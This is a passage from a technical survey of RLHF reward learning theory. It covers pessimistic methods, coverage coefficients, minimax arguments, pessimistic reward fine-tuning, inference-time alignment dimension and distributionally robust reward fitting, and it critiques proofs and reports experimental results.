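The factor 1/γ disappears if regret is measured in preference probability instead of reward. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) fits a preference function directly, without assuming that a reward exists. For a finite class P, its pessimistic method has a bound of 4√(2 · log(|P|/δ) · C/n), where C is a coverage coefficient. But C measures coverage of the target policy paired with every possible opponent, which is a much stronger requirement on the data.

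### The limit that coverage sets

Write Δ(y, y′) for the error of a reward r on the difference between two responses, that is, [r*(y) − r*(y′)] − [r(y) − r(y′)]. The coefficient C_F(π) is the largest value, over all r in the class, of

E[Δ(y, y′)] / √(E_data[Δ(y, y′)²]), with y drawn from π and y′ from ν,

or zero if no value is positive. It stands where √C(π) stood in the earlier bounds. If ν is the distribution of the second responses in the data, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives C_F(π) ≤ √C(π). The coefficient can be much smaller than that, because it only considers errors that some reward in the class could make. For linear rewards Zhan and colleagues show that a version computed on the actual dataset is never larger than the width w from the ellipsoid method.

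If the comparison policy is ν, the coefficient is zero. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy is no worse than ν, the policy whose reward the method subtracts, however poorly the data cover everything else.

A method cannot always guarantee a policy better than the responses in the data. Suppose each response has two parts, each either formal or casual, and the data compare only formal–casual responses with casual–formal ones. Under one reward, each formal part earns 1 and each casual part earns 0. Under another, the reverse holds. All the compared responses earn 1 under both rewards, so annotators split evenly and more of these comparisons cannot distinguish the rewards. If the MLE is the wrong reward, it still has zero error on the data, but the policy that maximises it has a regret of 2, the largest possible. Pessimism limits the regret to 1 by choosing a response that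 is half formal, and no method can guarantee a regret below 1 under both rewards.

This example restates Zhan and colleagues' construction in plain terms. Each style appears in half the data at each position, so coverage at each position looks good, but the data never include either of the two responses that could be best. They conclude that covering single steps is not enough when annotators judge whole responses. They also prove that if whole-response probability ratios can be as large as C, every method has regret of at least a constant times min{C − 1, √((C − 1)/n)} on some problem. For large n, this matches the upper bound's dependence on C and n, so no algorithm can remove the coverage factor without further assumptions on the reward.

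### From a constraint to a penalty

Checking whether a reward belongs to the uncertainty set takes only one pass over the data, but it is hard to find the worst reward in the set for each policy and then the policy with the best worst case. Zhan and colleagues suggest moving the likelihood constraint into the objective and alternating gradient steps on the policy and the reward. They don't prove a regret bound for this version.

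Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, do prove one. Their policy solves

max over π, min over r ∈ F of η · ( E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ) + L(r),

where L is the average logistic loss, "base" is a baseline policy like ν, and η sets the strength of the pessimism. A reward that makes π look bad now has to pay for it by fitting the comparisons worse. With β = 1/√n and η = √(24 · log(N/δ)/n) / (1 + e^R)², regret against any policy π is at most

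[ √6 · (1 + e^R)² · (C_F(π)² + 1) · √(log(N/δ)) + 4 · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ] / (4√n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here N is a covering number, which counts how many rewards it takes to approximate the whole class closely. For a finite class it is at most |F|.

The rate in n is the same as before, but the other factors are worse. Coverage appears squared because η does not depend on it. An error of size e on the data can lower the comparison policy's value by C_F · e and incurs a penalty proportional to e²/η, so the largest net reduction is proportional to C_F² · η. A developer who knew C_F could choose a smaller η and recover a linear dependence on C_F. The exponential factor is also larger, at about exp(2R) instead of exp(R). With a million candidates, n = 10,000, R = 1 and C_F = 1, the first term is 0.69. With R = 2 it is 3.5, which is more than the largest possible regret.

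What makes this form attractive is that the adversarial reward can be eliminated. If the minimum and maximum can trade places, the inner problem becomes ordinary KL-regularised maximisation, whose solution π_r has the closed form given earlier. That formula can be turned round to express the reward through the policy: r = β · log(π_r/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt. Substituting it leaves a loss in the policy alone:

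η · β · E_base[−log π(y | x)] + average of −log σ( β log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)) ).

The second term is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. The first is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on responses from the baseline policy. Each stage of the route from theorem to loss brings its own conditions:

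| Step | Main assumption | Can it be computed? |
|---|---|---|
| Fit by maximum likelihood | Bradley–Terry model, true reward in the class | Yes for linear rewards; only approximately for neural networks |
| Find the best worst case over the likelihood set | Data cover the comparison policy | Hard in general |
| Replace the set by a penalty | Same, with η and β set as in the theorem | Alternating gradient steps, with no guarantee of reaching the solution |
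| Swap minimum and maximum | Compact reward class and a convexity condition | Nothing to compute |
| Rewrite the reward as a policy | Policies unrestricted within the reference policy's support | Yes, by algebra |
| Minimise the combined loss | The network can represent the solution | Gradient descent, usually to an approximate optimum |

A convex class, such as linear rewards with bounded weights, satisfies the condition for the swap, but neural networks of a fixed architecture do not generally form a convex class.

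Liu and colleagues illustrate the extra term with three responses, a, b and c, and a single comparison, in which a beats b. The DPO loss is lowest when b has probability zero, whatever the probability of a, so a policy that answers c half the time can still minimise it. Adding −log π(a) to the loss moves all the probability to a.

They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, each with and without the supervised term, using the preferred responses as the baseline and η = 0.005. GPT-4 preferred the regularised model to the DPO model 56% of the time for one model and 54% for the other, on 150 test examples each. The standard error is about four percentage points, so neither result is clearly different from 50%. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions scored out of 10, scores rose from 7.28 to 7.38 and from 7.69 to 7.92. The regularised models also gave higher probability to the preferred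 responses during training, but the supervised term directly trains them to do this. The experiments did not measure whether the true reward fell as the learned reward rose, so they provide only indirect evidence about overoptimisation.

### Whether KL regularisation makes pessimism unnecessary

This machinery may be unnecessary, because the MLE alone can come close to the best KL-penalised objective, as the linear case showed. Wu and colleagues also prove an online version of this result for finite reward classes, in which the learner collects a new comparison in each round and refits. Apart from the factor e^(1/β) noted earlier, the learner's total penalised regret over T rounds grows only like log T, multiplied by a measure of how often new data can contradict what was inferred from the old data.

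Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves what looks like a stronger result, that total regret stays bounded however long learning continues. The algorithm is again plain fitting followed by KL-regularised maximisation, but the regret here measures only the response that the fitted reward ranks highest. The randomised policy that generates responses during training can still be far from its target.

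Kang assumes realisability, a compact reward class and a margin, meaning that under every reward in the class, the best response to each prompt beats all others by at least a fixed amount. A reward that ranks the wrong response first must then have a noticeably higher expected loss on comparisons drawn from the reference policy. If rewards lie between −B and B, the KL penalty keeps each response's probability within a factor of M = e^(2B/β) of its reference probability. Since each comparison involves two responses, the loss gap on the data the learner collects is smaller by a factor of at most M². The probability of ranking the wrong response first therefore falls exponentially with the number of rounds, so its sum over all rounds is finite.

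That sum can be very large because the bound depends on the inverse square of the reduced gap, and therefore on M⁴. With B = 1, M⁴ is about 3,000 when β = 1 and about 5 × 10³⁴ when β = 0.1.

For a fixed dataset drawn from the reference policy, Kang proves that expected regret falls exponentially in n, with no factor of M. Coverage still affects the bound through the loss gap. If two rewards in the class differ only on a response that the reference policy generates with probability p, their expected losses differ by an amount of order p, and the sample size in the theorem grows like 1/p². If the best response had a reference probability of one in a million, the required sample size would include a factor of about 10¹².

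Kang's simulations do not test this difficulty, because with six possible responses and a uniform reference policy, no policy can make a response more than six times as likely as the reference does. Over 50 runs for each of three penalties, online regret fell almost to zero within 100 rounds. With fixed datasets of up to 1,000 comparisons, an exponential curve explained 87.5% of the variance in log regret, compared with 65.6% for a 1/n curve. Kang chose a problem in which the best response always leads by at least 0.27.

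Margins also help plain maximisation in older results. Zhan and colleagues show that when annotators compare single actions instead of whole responses, and the best action leads by a fixed margin, choosing greedily from the MLE needs only about 1/ε comparisons for a regret of ε. The data must cover the situations the best policy encounters, and one side of the comparisons must cover every available action.

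### How large the ratios are in practice

Ye and colleagues report that the average ratio π/π_ref exceeds e²⁵, about 7 × 10¹⁰, in training runs from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The figure they cite plots the square root of the KL divergence against the reward model's score, so 25 is probably a KL divergence rather than the logarithm of a measured average ratio. Their conclusion still holds, because the coverage coefficient C(π) is at least e^KL by Jensen's inequality, and e^KL is about 7 × 10¹⁰ when the divergence is 25 nats.

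At that value, √C is about 270,000, so the Cauchy–Schwarz bound allows a value error of 0.1 even if the reward model's root-mean-square error on the data is only 4 × 10⁻⁷. Ratios this large are consistent with Kang's theorem, because a reward range of 2.5 with β = 0.1 already gives M = e²⁵. But M⁴ is then about 3 × 10⁴³, which makes the regret bound too large to be useful in practice. Greedy fitting has useful guarantees when the penalty is strong enough to keep the policy close to its starting point, but published training runs moved the policy much further away.

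Data from a different model can be even worse. Ye and colleagues considered using Gemma-7B-it to collect data for aligning the smaller Gemma-2B-it, and measured an average KL divergence of 456.4 between the two on 15,000 prompts. The exponential of 456.4 is about 10¹⁹⁸. A comparison policy this far from the reference would add 4.6 to Liu and colleagues' regret bound at n = 10,000, before any coverage factor.

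Ye and colleagues infer that the coverage coefficient "probably explodes" in realistic settings. The inference is well supported for coefficients based on probability ratios, but C_F can stay moderate if the reward class generalises correctly from the responses in the data to those of the new policy. Measuring C_F would require knowing the true reward.

A developer can also collect new comparisons from the trained policy, which improves coverage of the responses it is now likely to produce. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* tested this with 52-billion-parameter models and two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset used only responses from the original models, and the other also included equal shares of responses selected by a reward model and responses from RLHF-trained policies. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained on the mixture, and because the datasets were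 about the same size, the gain did not come from having more data.

Ye and colleagues found a similar advantage with simulated annotators. After three rounds of new comparisons, their model won 78% of the time against a model trained on a fixed dataset, as judged by the same preference model that had supplied the labels. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 as the judge, their model won 17.7% of the time against GPT-4's own answers, compared with 9.4% for the fixed-data model.

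## Whether one robust reward can be fixed before the policy is chosen

Max–min pessimism picks the policy with the best worst case, and the worst reward can differ between policies. Standard training code uses one reward model, fixed in advance, for reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. If one robust reward were enough, developers could change only the reward learning stage and leave policy optimisation as it is.

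One robust reward can be fixed before the policy is chosen if each response's reward can lie anywhere between its own lower and upper limits, whatever the other rewards are. The reward that puts every response at its lower limit is then the worst one for every policy. However, pessimistic methods for comparison data subtract the average reward of a baseline policy, which makes the worst reward depend on the policy. If the baseline is an even split between two responses, a policy that always gives the first does worst when the first reward is low and the second is high, while a policy that always gives the second does worst in the opposite case.

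Similarly, for decisions with several steps and uncertain transition probabilities, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that the order of the minimum and maximum can be swapped if an adversary chooses the transitions separately for each state and action, but notes that this does not give one worst case for all policies.

### When the minimum and maximum can trade places

Suppose the rewards for two responses can be (t, 1 − t) for any t from 0 to 1. A policy that gives the first response with probability p has expected reward p when t = 1 and 1 − p when t = 0, so its worst-case value is the smaller of the two. The best policy is an even split, which guarantees ½. Taking the lowest possible reward for each response separately gives (0, 0), which is a valid lower bound but assigns every policy the same value.

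A developer can fix the reward first by finding the best policy's score under each reward, then choosing the reward for which this score is lowest. This replaces max over π of min over r with min over r of max over π. Reversing the order never lowers the value, because the policy can now adapt to a known reward. In the example, the best policy under (t, 1 − t) earns the larger of t and 1 − t. This is lowest at (½, ½), where it equals ½, so both orders give the same value.

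Liu and colleagues use a minimax theorem that Fan proved in 1953 to say when this happens. It is enough that:

- the policy set is convex, and the objective is concave in the policy;
- the reward set is convex and compact, and the objective is convex and continuous in the reward.

Their policy set contains every policy that stays within the reference policy's support, so it includes all mixtures of its members. Expected reward is linear in the policy, and subtracting a KL penalty keeps the objective concave. Expected reward is also linear in the reward, and the logistic loss is convex. (A slightly weaker condition than a convex reward set suffices. For any two rewards and any weights, some reward in the set must do at least as well for the adversary as the weighted average, against every policy at once.)

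Removing either kind of convexity from the example opens a gap:

| Possible rewards | Possible policies | Max–min value | Min–max value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1) and all mixtures | all, including randomised | ½ | ½ |
| only (1, 0) and (0, 1) | all, including randomised | ½ | 1 |
| (1, 0), (0, 1) and all mixtures | always first or always second | 0 | ½ |

Neural policies of a fixed architecture generally do not form a convex set, and neither do neural rewards.

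### A worst-case reward that leaves every policy tied

The two procedures can produce different policies even when their values are equal. The worst-case reward in the example is (½, ½), and every policy earns ½ under it. A developer who maximises this reward may therefore get a policy that always gives the first response, which earns 0 if the true reward is (0, 1).

The implication holds in one direction only. Write f(π, r) for the objective, π̂ for the robust policy and r̂ for the worst-case reward. If the two orders have the same value, then

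max over π of f(π, r̂) = min over r of f(π̂, r) ≤ f(π̂, r̂) ≤ max over π of f(π, r̂).

The first and last expressions are the same, so all of them are equal. The robust policy is therefore one of the best policies for r̂. There may be others, and the developer cannot tell from r̂ alone which to choose.

Such ties are common in this kind of problem. An adversary who wants to lower the best policy's score will lower the reward of the best response until another response is equally good, unless the comparison data limit the change first. Lowering it further would not help, because the policy would switch to the other response.

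### How KL regularisation breaks the tie

With a KL penalty of strength β, the penalised value of a policy π under a reward r equals a constant minus β · KL(π ‖ π_r), where π_r is the policy proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). A KL divergence is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π_r is the only maximiser. The robust policy maximises the penalised value under the worst-case reward r̂, so it must be π_r̂. Liu and colleagues use this argument to prove that a developer can find the worst-case reward first and the policy second, provided that the convexity conditions hold and the penalty is the same in both steps.

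If the reference policy is an even split, the worst-case reward is still (½, ½), and the even split is the unique best policy for that reward. An uneven reference policy shows why the penalty must stay. Suppose the reference policy gives the first response 80% of the time and β = 0.5. The worst-case reward is then about (0.15, 0.85), and the best penalised policy is again an even split. Maximising (0.15, 0.85) without the penalty would produce a policy that always gives the second response, which could earn 0.

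*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) explains the same behaviour by treating the penalty as an adversary. This adversary lowers the reward of each action by β · log(π/π_ref), which raises it for actions that the policy has made less likely. All actions then have the same value, which is about 0.39 for both responses in the lopsided example. The adjusted reward alone therefore gives no reason to prefer the even split.

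Any positive β makes the best response unique, but a small β makes it sensitive to small errors in the reward. Suppose the reference policy is an even split and training produces the reward (0.51, 0.49) instead of (½, ½). The policy then guarantees 0.45 at β = 0.1, 0.12 at β = 0.01, and almost nothing at β = 0.001.

### Pessimistic reward fine-tuning

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, propose to do without the KL penalty. Their method, pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), takes an ordinary reward model and lowers its scores for the responses that best-of-n sampling would select. Write k for the number of responses drawn, since n already stands for the number of comparisons. Up to a constant factor, PET solves

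min over r, max over π of η · (E_π[r] − E_ref[r]) + L(r),

where π ranges over best-of-k policies with the same base policy. This is close to Liu and colleagues' objective in its reversed order, with L and η as before, the KL term removed and a restricted set of policies.

Among best-of-k policies, the one that ranks responses by r maximises the average score under r, because it always picks the highest-scoring of the k samples. This solves the inner maximisation over policies and leaves only the minimisation over r.

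Each training step uses a batch of prompts and comparisons. For each prompt, PET draws k responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest current score. It also draws one response from the reference policy. A gradient step on the reward model then reduces the score difference between these two responses while keeping the logistic loss low. The selected responses stay fixed during the step, because a small change in the reward does not alter which response scores highest unless two are tied for first. After fine-tuning, a developer optimises a new policy against the resulting reward.

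Theorem 3.3 in the paper bounds the regret of the best-of-k policy for the exact solution r̂, assuming that the class contains the true reward and that all rewards lie between −R and R. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's regret against any best-of-k policy that the data cover is at most Liu and colleagues' bound without its KL term.

The proof does not handle ties. It splits regret into the three brackets from the opening decomposition, and to control the overestimate of the learned policy it treats r̂ as the worst reward for that policy. But PET chooses r̂ to minimise the maximum over policies, which is a different problem. In the two-response example, r̂ is (½, ½), while the worst reward for a policy that always gives the first response is (0, 1). The paper does not assume convexity, and best-of-k policies do not form a convex set, so swapping the order of the minimum and maximum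 may even change the value.

The gap affects the theorem as well as its proof. Suppose the example also has a third response and a baseline response, with rewards of 0.4 and 0. The reference policy always gives the baseline, while the base policy generates all four responses equally often. Annotators compare the third response with the baseline a million times, and they compare the first two so rarely that no such pair appears in the data. PET then sets the first two rewards to ½ each, and best-of-64 almost always returns one of those two responses. If ties are broken in favour of the first response and the true rewards of the first two are 0 and 1, best-of-64 gets a reward of about 0. The third response, which the data cover well, would have given 0.4. If the class also contains a reward that ranks the third response first, the theorem implies a regret below 0.1 here, so the theorem needs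 a further assumption.

Xu and colleagues count the missing KL term as an advantage because the bound is smaller without that term. In Liu and colleagues' argument, though, the KL term makes the best response unique.

### What the PET experiments found

Xu and colleagues used models with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. A larger language model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, compared each summary with one written by a human. With best-of-k sampling, PET raised the win rate at every k they tried:

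| Responses drawn (k) | Ordinary reward | PET reward |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.4% | 38.2% |
| 32 | 32.0% | 36.6% |
| 64 | 32.0% | 39.2% |
| 128 | 34.2% | 36.8% |

The table's caption in the paper names a film-review dataset, but the text and the human summaries suggest that the results are for the Reddit data. The gain of 7.2 points at k = 64 is sizeable, but it is weak evidence about overoptimisation because the win rate with the ordinary reward was still rising at k = 128. PET seems to have improved the ranking of responses before any decline began.

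The stronger test used reinforcement learning, with the algorithm PPO, to train a policy on each reward with and without a KL penalty:

| Reward | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| PET | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward collapsed and the one trained on the PET reward did not. This is good evidence that PET removed errors that PPO would otherwise exploit. The PET policy also did well despite moving very far from the reference policy. However, PET without a penalty barely beat the ordinary reward with a penalty, averaging 41.4% against 40.5% across two random seeds. The PET policy did better in direct comparisons, winning 57.2% of the time against PPO with the ordinary reward and a penalty, but only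 about 51% against DPO.

Theorem 3.3 would not explain the PPO result even if its proof were complete. It is about best-of-k policies, and best-of-64 can move at most about 3.2 nats from its base policy. PET trained the reward against policies in that range, and PPO then reached 114 nats.

### Learnable tasks on which a fixed reward fails

A different kind of obstacle remains even when a developer can solve every optimisation problem exactly. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, study rewards that are 1 (good) or 0 (bad), as when a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem. The learner sees n prompts, each with k responses from the reference policy, all correctly labelled. For a new prompt, it receives k fresh responses and must select a good one with probability at least 1 − ε.

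The class contains the true reward. The reference policy gives a good response with probability at least γ on essentially every prompt, so if we draw (1/γ) · log(1/ε) responses, at least one is likely to be good. With γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, that is 30 responses.

In their first example there are infinitely many prompts and two possible responses. Under every reward in the class, the first response is good, while the second can be good or bad at each prompt independently. A learner can solve this task without data by picking the first response whenever it is among the candidates. If it isn't, every candidate is the second response, so picking that is correct if any candidate is good. Yet fitting a reward to the labels can fail, because the fitted reward may rate the second response as good at every new prompt. The two responses then tie, and breaking the tie in favour of the second gives a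 bad answer whenever that response is bad.

In their second example, every binary reward fixed before the candidates arrive fails. Each prompt has 2p + 1 possible responses in a known order and a hidden threshold s between 1 and 2p. Responses up to s are good and later ones are bad. The reference policy produces only responses s and s + 1, each half the time, so the learner should always pick the candidate that comes earlier in the order.

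A fixed binary reward must work for every possible threshold at a new prompt. It ranks the pair correctly only if its value drops from 1 to 0 between s and s + 1, and wrongly if its value rises. The whole sequence can have at most one more drop than rises, and every other pair is a tie. If the threshold is uniformly random and ties break at random, the chance of success is at most ½ + 1/(4p), which is 52.5% for 21 responses. Breaking ties in favour of the earlier response would succeed, but that rule contains information that the binary reward lacks. A real-valued reward could contain it, for instance by scoring response j as −j.

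Pessimism also succeeds here if the developer applies it after seeing the candidates. Hanneke and colleagues keep only the rewards that agree with the training labels and under which at least one candidate is good. They then give each response its lowest reward within this set. Only the earlier candidate is good under all the remaining rewards, so the method selects it. This pessimistic reward depends on the candidates, so a developer could not have fixed it before seeing them.

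This form of pessimism also fails in the third example, which is the same as the first except that the two responses swap roles at one unknown prompt. At any new prompt, the rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both possible, so the lowest reward is 0 for both responses and the method can't choose between them. This is the two-response problem from the start of the section. The task is still easy, because picking the first response at every new prompt fails on at most one prompt. If that prompt is common, it will probably appear in the training data.

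This failure comes from fixing a lower bound for each response by taking the minimum separately at each prompt. That ignores the fact that any single reward in the class can make the first response bad at only one prompt. Max–min pessimism over a policy's average reward, as in the methods of Zhan and colleagues, would do well on the same example if the developer knew the prompt distribution. Its worst-case loss from always giving the first response at new prompts is the probability of the most common new prompt.

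### The alignment dimension and a pairwise tournament

Hanneke and colleagues show that a binary class is learnable in this setting if and only if its alignment dimension is finite. This dimension is the largest d for which the class shatters some set of d triples, each consisting of a prompt and two responses. The class shatters a set of d triples if, for each of the 2^d ways to choose one response from every triple, some reward in the class marks the chosen responses as good and the others as bad.

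The dimension is 0 in the first two examples, because no pair can occur in both orders. It is 1 in the third, because one pair can be reversed but two pairs at different prompts cannot both be reversed. The VC dimension, the standard measure for learning binary labels, is infinite in the first and third examples. It measures how hard it is to label every response, including responses whose labels do not affect the selection.

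Their successful method learns to compare two responses instead of scoring each one. For each training prompt, it draws a random pair of responses and keeps the pair if exactly one is good. It then trains a comparator on the kept pairs. For a new prompt, the comparator judges every pair of candidates, and the method returns a response that wins the most comparisons.

Suppose there are G good and B bad responses, and the comparator picks the good response in every pair that has one of each. Each good response then has at least B wins and each bad response has at most B − 1, so the response with the most wins is good. The comparator's choices between two good or two bad responses do not affect this result.

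The tournament needs k of at least (1/γ) · log(2/ε), and a number of training prompts of order

(k²/ε) · (d + log(1/δ)),

apart from logarithmic factors. With γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, k is 37 and there are 666 pairs of candidates. The proof allows each pair an error probability of only about 0.00004, so that all of them are likely to be right together. For d = 10 and δ = 0.05, the expression is about 360,000 prompts before constants and logarithms.

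Some dependence on d is unavoidable. If d is more than 4nk², most sets of candidates contain only pairs for which there is no training data, and an adversary can choose the good response in each pair by a coin flip. For every learner, there is then some problem on which it has at least a 2/7 chance of an error rate of 1/8 or more.

Most reward models in RLHF give real-valued scores, so the examples do not show that fixed rewards fail there generally. A real-valued score is enough when the alignment dimension is 0 and each prompt has finitely many responses. The sets of responses that different rewards mark as good must then be nested, so a developer can rank each response by how many of these sets contain it. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether learning a real-valued reward first can succeed for every learnable class. They also leave open the case of real-valued true rewards with preference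 labels, where it is not yet clear how to state that the reference policy is good enough.

### Alternating between the reward and new labels

The approaches so far use a fixed set of labels. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) proposes collecting new labels as the policy changes. A developer fits a reward model to all the labels so far, trains a policy to maximise it, asks people to judge that policy's responses, adds the judgements to the data, and repeats. The stated goal is a reward model r̂ that minimises the largest value of |J(π) − Ĵ(π)| over all policies.

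New labels can resolve a tie that a fixed dataset cannot. If a policy trained on the rewards (½, ½) always gives the first response, comparing that response with the second will show which is better, so the next reward model no longer has to allow for both orders.

The proposed loop does not quite match its stated goal. A policy that maximises the learned reward will find responses that the reward model overrates, but it may never produce good responses that the reward model underrates. The goal also penalises a harmless constant error in the reward. Measuring each value relative to a baseline policy would fix this second problem.

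The paper's theorems and experiments concern learned simulators of physical environments, where the learner can measure the true outcome of an action. One theorem shows that if suitable online learning methods update both the simulator and the choice of training data, their averages over time approach a solution of a regularised version of the game. On five control tasks, the method reduced prediction error in the most sensitive regions by factors of 1.55 to 2.20. On four tasks, policies trained only in the learned simulator came close to the best real performance, while policies from an ordinary simulator failed on three. Dann and colleagues leave tests on language models to future work. With language models, each round would need new human judgements, and the policy would be a neural network that only approximately maximises the current reward.

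## Training the reward model for shifted prompts and responses

New human judgements are expensive, so developers often have to use existing comparisons, which may not resemble the prompts and responses that the reward model will score later. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) prepares for this mismatch by fitting the reward to the worst distribution within a fixed distance of the data. Its uncertainty set contains distributions of comparisons, whereas the sets in the previous sections contained rewards.

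The robust version of reward fitting solves

min over r, max over Q with D(Q, P) ≤ ρ, of E_Q[−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))],

where P is the distribution of the data, D is a distance between distributions and ρ is the radius of the set. In effect, an adversary sees the reward model and then picks the Q that makes its loss as large as possible.

### What each distance lets the adversary do

Suppose a reward model has losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.2 on four equally weighted comparisons, for an average of 0.5. The table shows what an adversary with a radius of 0.25 can do under four common distances.

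| Distance | Definition of D(Q, P) | Weights on the four losses | Worst-case average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ½ Σ \|Q − P\| | 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.775 |
| χ² | ½ Σ (Q − P)²/P | 0.09, 0.13, 0.25, 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Kullback–Leibler | Σ Q log(Q/P) | 0.11, 0.12, 0.20, 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Wasserstein (type 2) | root-mean-square distance moved, by the cheapest plan | unchanged, but the comparisons move | about 0.61 |

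With total variation, the adversary can move a fraction ρ of the weight to any comparisons. Here it moves a quarter of the weight from the smallest loss to the largest. Concentrating all of that weight on one comparison, however rare, does not increase the distance. The χ² distance penalises such concentration, and the adversary raises each weight in proportion to how far its comparison's loss exceeds the average. A KL adversary multiplies each weight by exp(loss/τ), where the temperature τ depends on the radius. The radii of different distances are not comparable, so the table does not rank the sets by severity.

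In these three cases the adversary can only reweight comparisons that the data distribution already produces. If no one asked about tax law, reweighting can't add a tax question. A Wasserstein adversary can instead alter the comparisons, with a penalty that depends on how far it moves them. The figure of 0.61 applies when that distance is the change in the fitted reward difference and the labels stay fixed. For text, a developer must choose a distance between prompts and responses, and how meaningful the guarantee is depends on that choice.

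The adversary can also change how often each response wins. Suppose all comparisons involve one pair with a true reward difference of 2, so the better response wins 88% of the time. A total-variation adversary with ρ = 0.2 lowers this to 68%, and the robust fit gives a reward difference of log(0.68/0.32) ≈ 0.76. Once ρ reaches about 0.38, the adversary can lower the win rate to 50%, and the robust reward scores both responses equally.

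This loss of signal occurs because labels can shift along with prompts and responses. If only prompts and responses could shift, the true reward would minimise the expected loss under every distribution in the set, given realisability and the Bradley–Terry model. Robust fitting would then matter only when data are limited or the reward class is wrong.

### Reweighting within a minibatch

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, apply total-variation DRO to reward fitting with a small change to standard training code. (They also propose a robust policy step.) Each iteration has three parts:

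1. Draw a batch of b comparisons and compute their losses.
2. Find the weights within distance ρ of equal weighting that give the largest weighted loss.
3. Take a gradient step on that weighted loss.

In a batch of 16 with ρ = 0.2, the comparison with the largest loss receives 26% of the weight instead of 6%. With ρ = 1, it receives all the weight.

The adversary is weaker in a batch than on the full distribution, because it can only use the comparisons in that batch. In the four-loss example with ρ = 0.25, the average worst-case loss is 0.50 for batches of one and about 0.61 for batches of two, compared with 0.775 for the full distribution. Mandal and colleagues bound this bias by

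3 · ℓ_max · (1 + 2ρ) · √((4 + log b)/b),

where ℓ_max is the largest possible loss.

Their Theorem 1 combines the bias with a standard result on stochastic gradient descent. With linear rewards the loss is convex and its worst case is too, so gradient descent approaches the global minimum of the average batch objective. If the weight vector has length at most F, the expected robust loss of the averaged weights is within order ε of the best possible after about 1/ε² iterations. Each iteration uses a batch of size b, where b/log b is about F²(1 + 2ρ)²/ε², so the total is roughly 1/ε⁴ comparisons.

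The constants in the bias bound are large. With F = 1 and ρ = 0.2, the bound is about 11 for a batch of 16, although the loss cannot exceed 2.13. The bound falls below 0.1 only when the batch size reaches about 480,000.

The bias bound also has a gap, because its proof bounds the root-mean-square size of the adversary's density ratio, Q/P, by its average size, which is not valid in general. Suppose the loss is 1 on one comparison in 100 million and 0 on all others. With ρ = 0.2, the adversary on the full distribution puts 20% of the weight on the rare comparison, which gives a robust loss of 0.2. Only about one in 10,000 batches of 10,000 comparisons contains the rare one, so the average batch loss is almost zero. The bias is therefore about 0.2, which exceeds the bound of 0.15.

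Mandal and colleagues adapted an argument for χ² sets, which works because a χ² radius directly limits the root-mean-square ratio. For total variation, Theorem 1 needs a further assumption, such as one that rules out rare, large losses.

For nonlinear rewards, the authors claim only convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero but the loss need not be the lowest possible. Guaranteeing convergence to the global minimum requires a further assumption, such as the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared gradient norm is at least a positive constant times the excess loss. Even convergence to a stationary point needs more argument, because the bias bound applies to the loss, not its gradient.

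### Why a small robust loss does not bound regret

Theorem 1 bounds the robust training loss, not the regret of a policy trained on the resulting reward. In the single-pair example with a radius above 0.38, the reward that scores both responses equally has the lowest possible robust loss. Its error under the theorem is therefore zero, but it provides no training signal favouring the better response.

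The trained policy can also lie outside the uncertainty set. If no two responses have the same score, the total-variation distance from the base policy is 0.25 for best-of-2 sampling, 0.47 for best-of-4 and 0.92 for best-of-64. A radius large enough to include best-of-64 would let the adversary erase nearly all the information in the labels. A regret bound would require connecting the loss on the shifted data to the reward error on the policy's own responses, which brings back the coverage coefficient.

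### Reward-model results for Gemma-2B

Mandal and colleagues trained reward models for two epochs from Gemma-2B-it, a 2-billion-parameter language model, on 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback dataset. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which the better response is known. The scores are percentages of pairs ranked correctly, with standard errors over five runs.

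| Training | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.5 ± 0.2 | 45.0 ± 0.4 | 81.0 ± 0.2 | 66.8 ± 1.8 | 72.3 ± 0.4 |
| ρ = 0.1 | 96.6 ± 0.1 | 44.3 ± 0.4 | 80.8 ± 0.2 | 68.9 ± 0.3 | 72.7 ± 0.1 |
| ρ = 0.2 | 97.1 ± 0.3 | 42.5 ± 0.6 | 80.9 ± 0.3 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 72.9 ± 0.5 |
| ρ = 0.4 | 87.2 ± 2.6 | 33.5 ± 3.7 | 71.2 ± 2.8 | 52.1 ± 7.3 | 61.0 ± 4.0 |
| ρ = 1.0 | 60.6 ± 12.2 | 32.3 ± 7.5 | 48.2 ± 9.2 | 44.7 ± 10.9 | 46.4 ± 8.7 |

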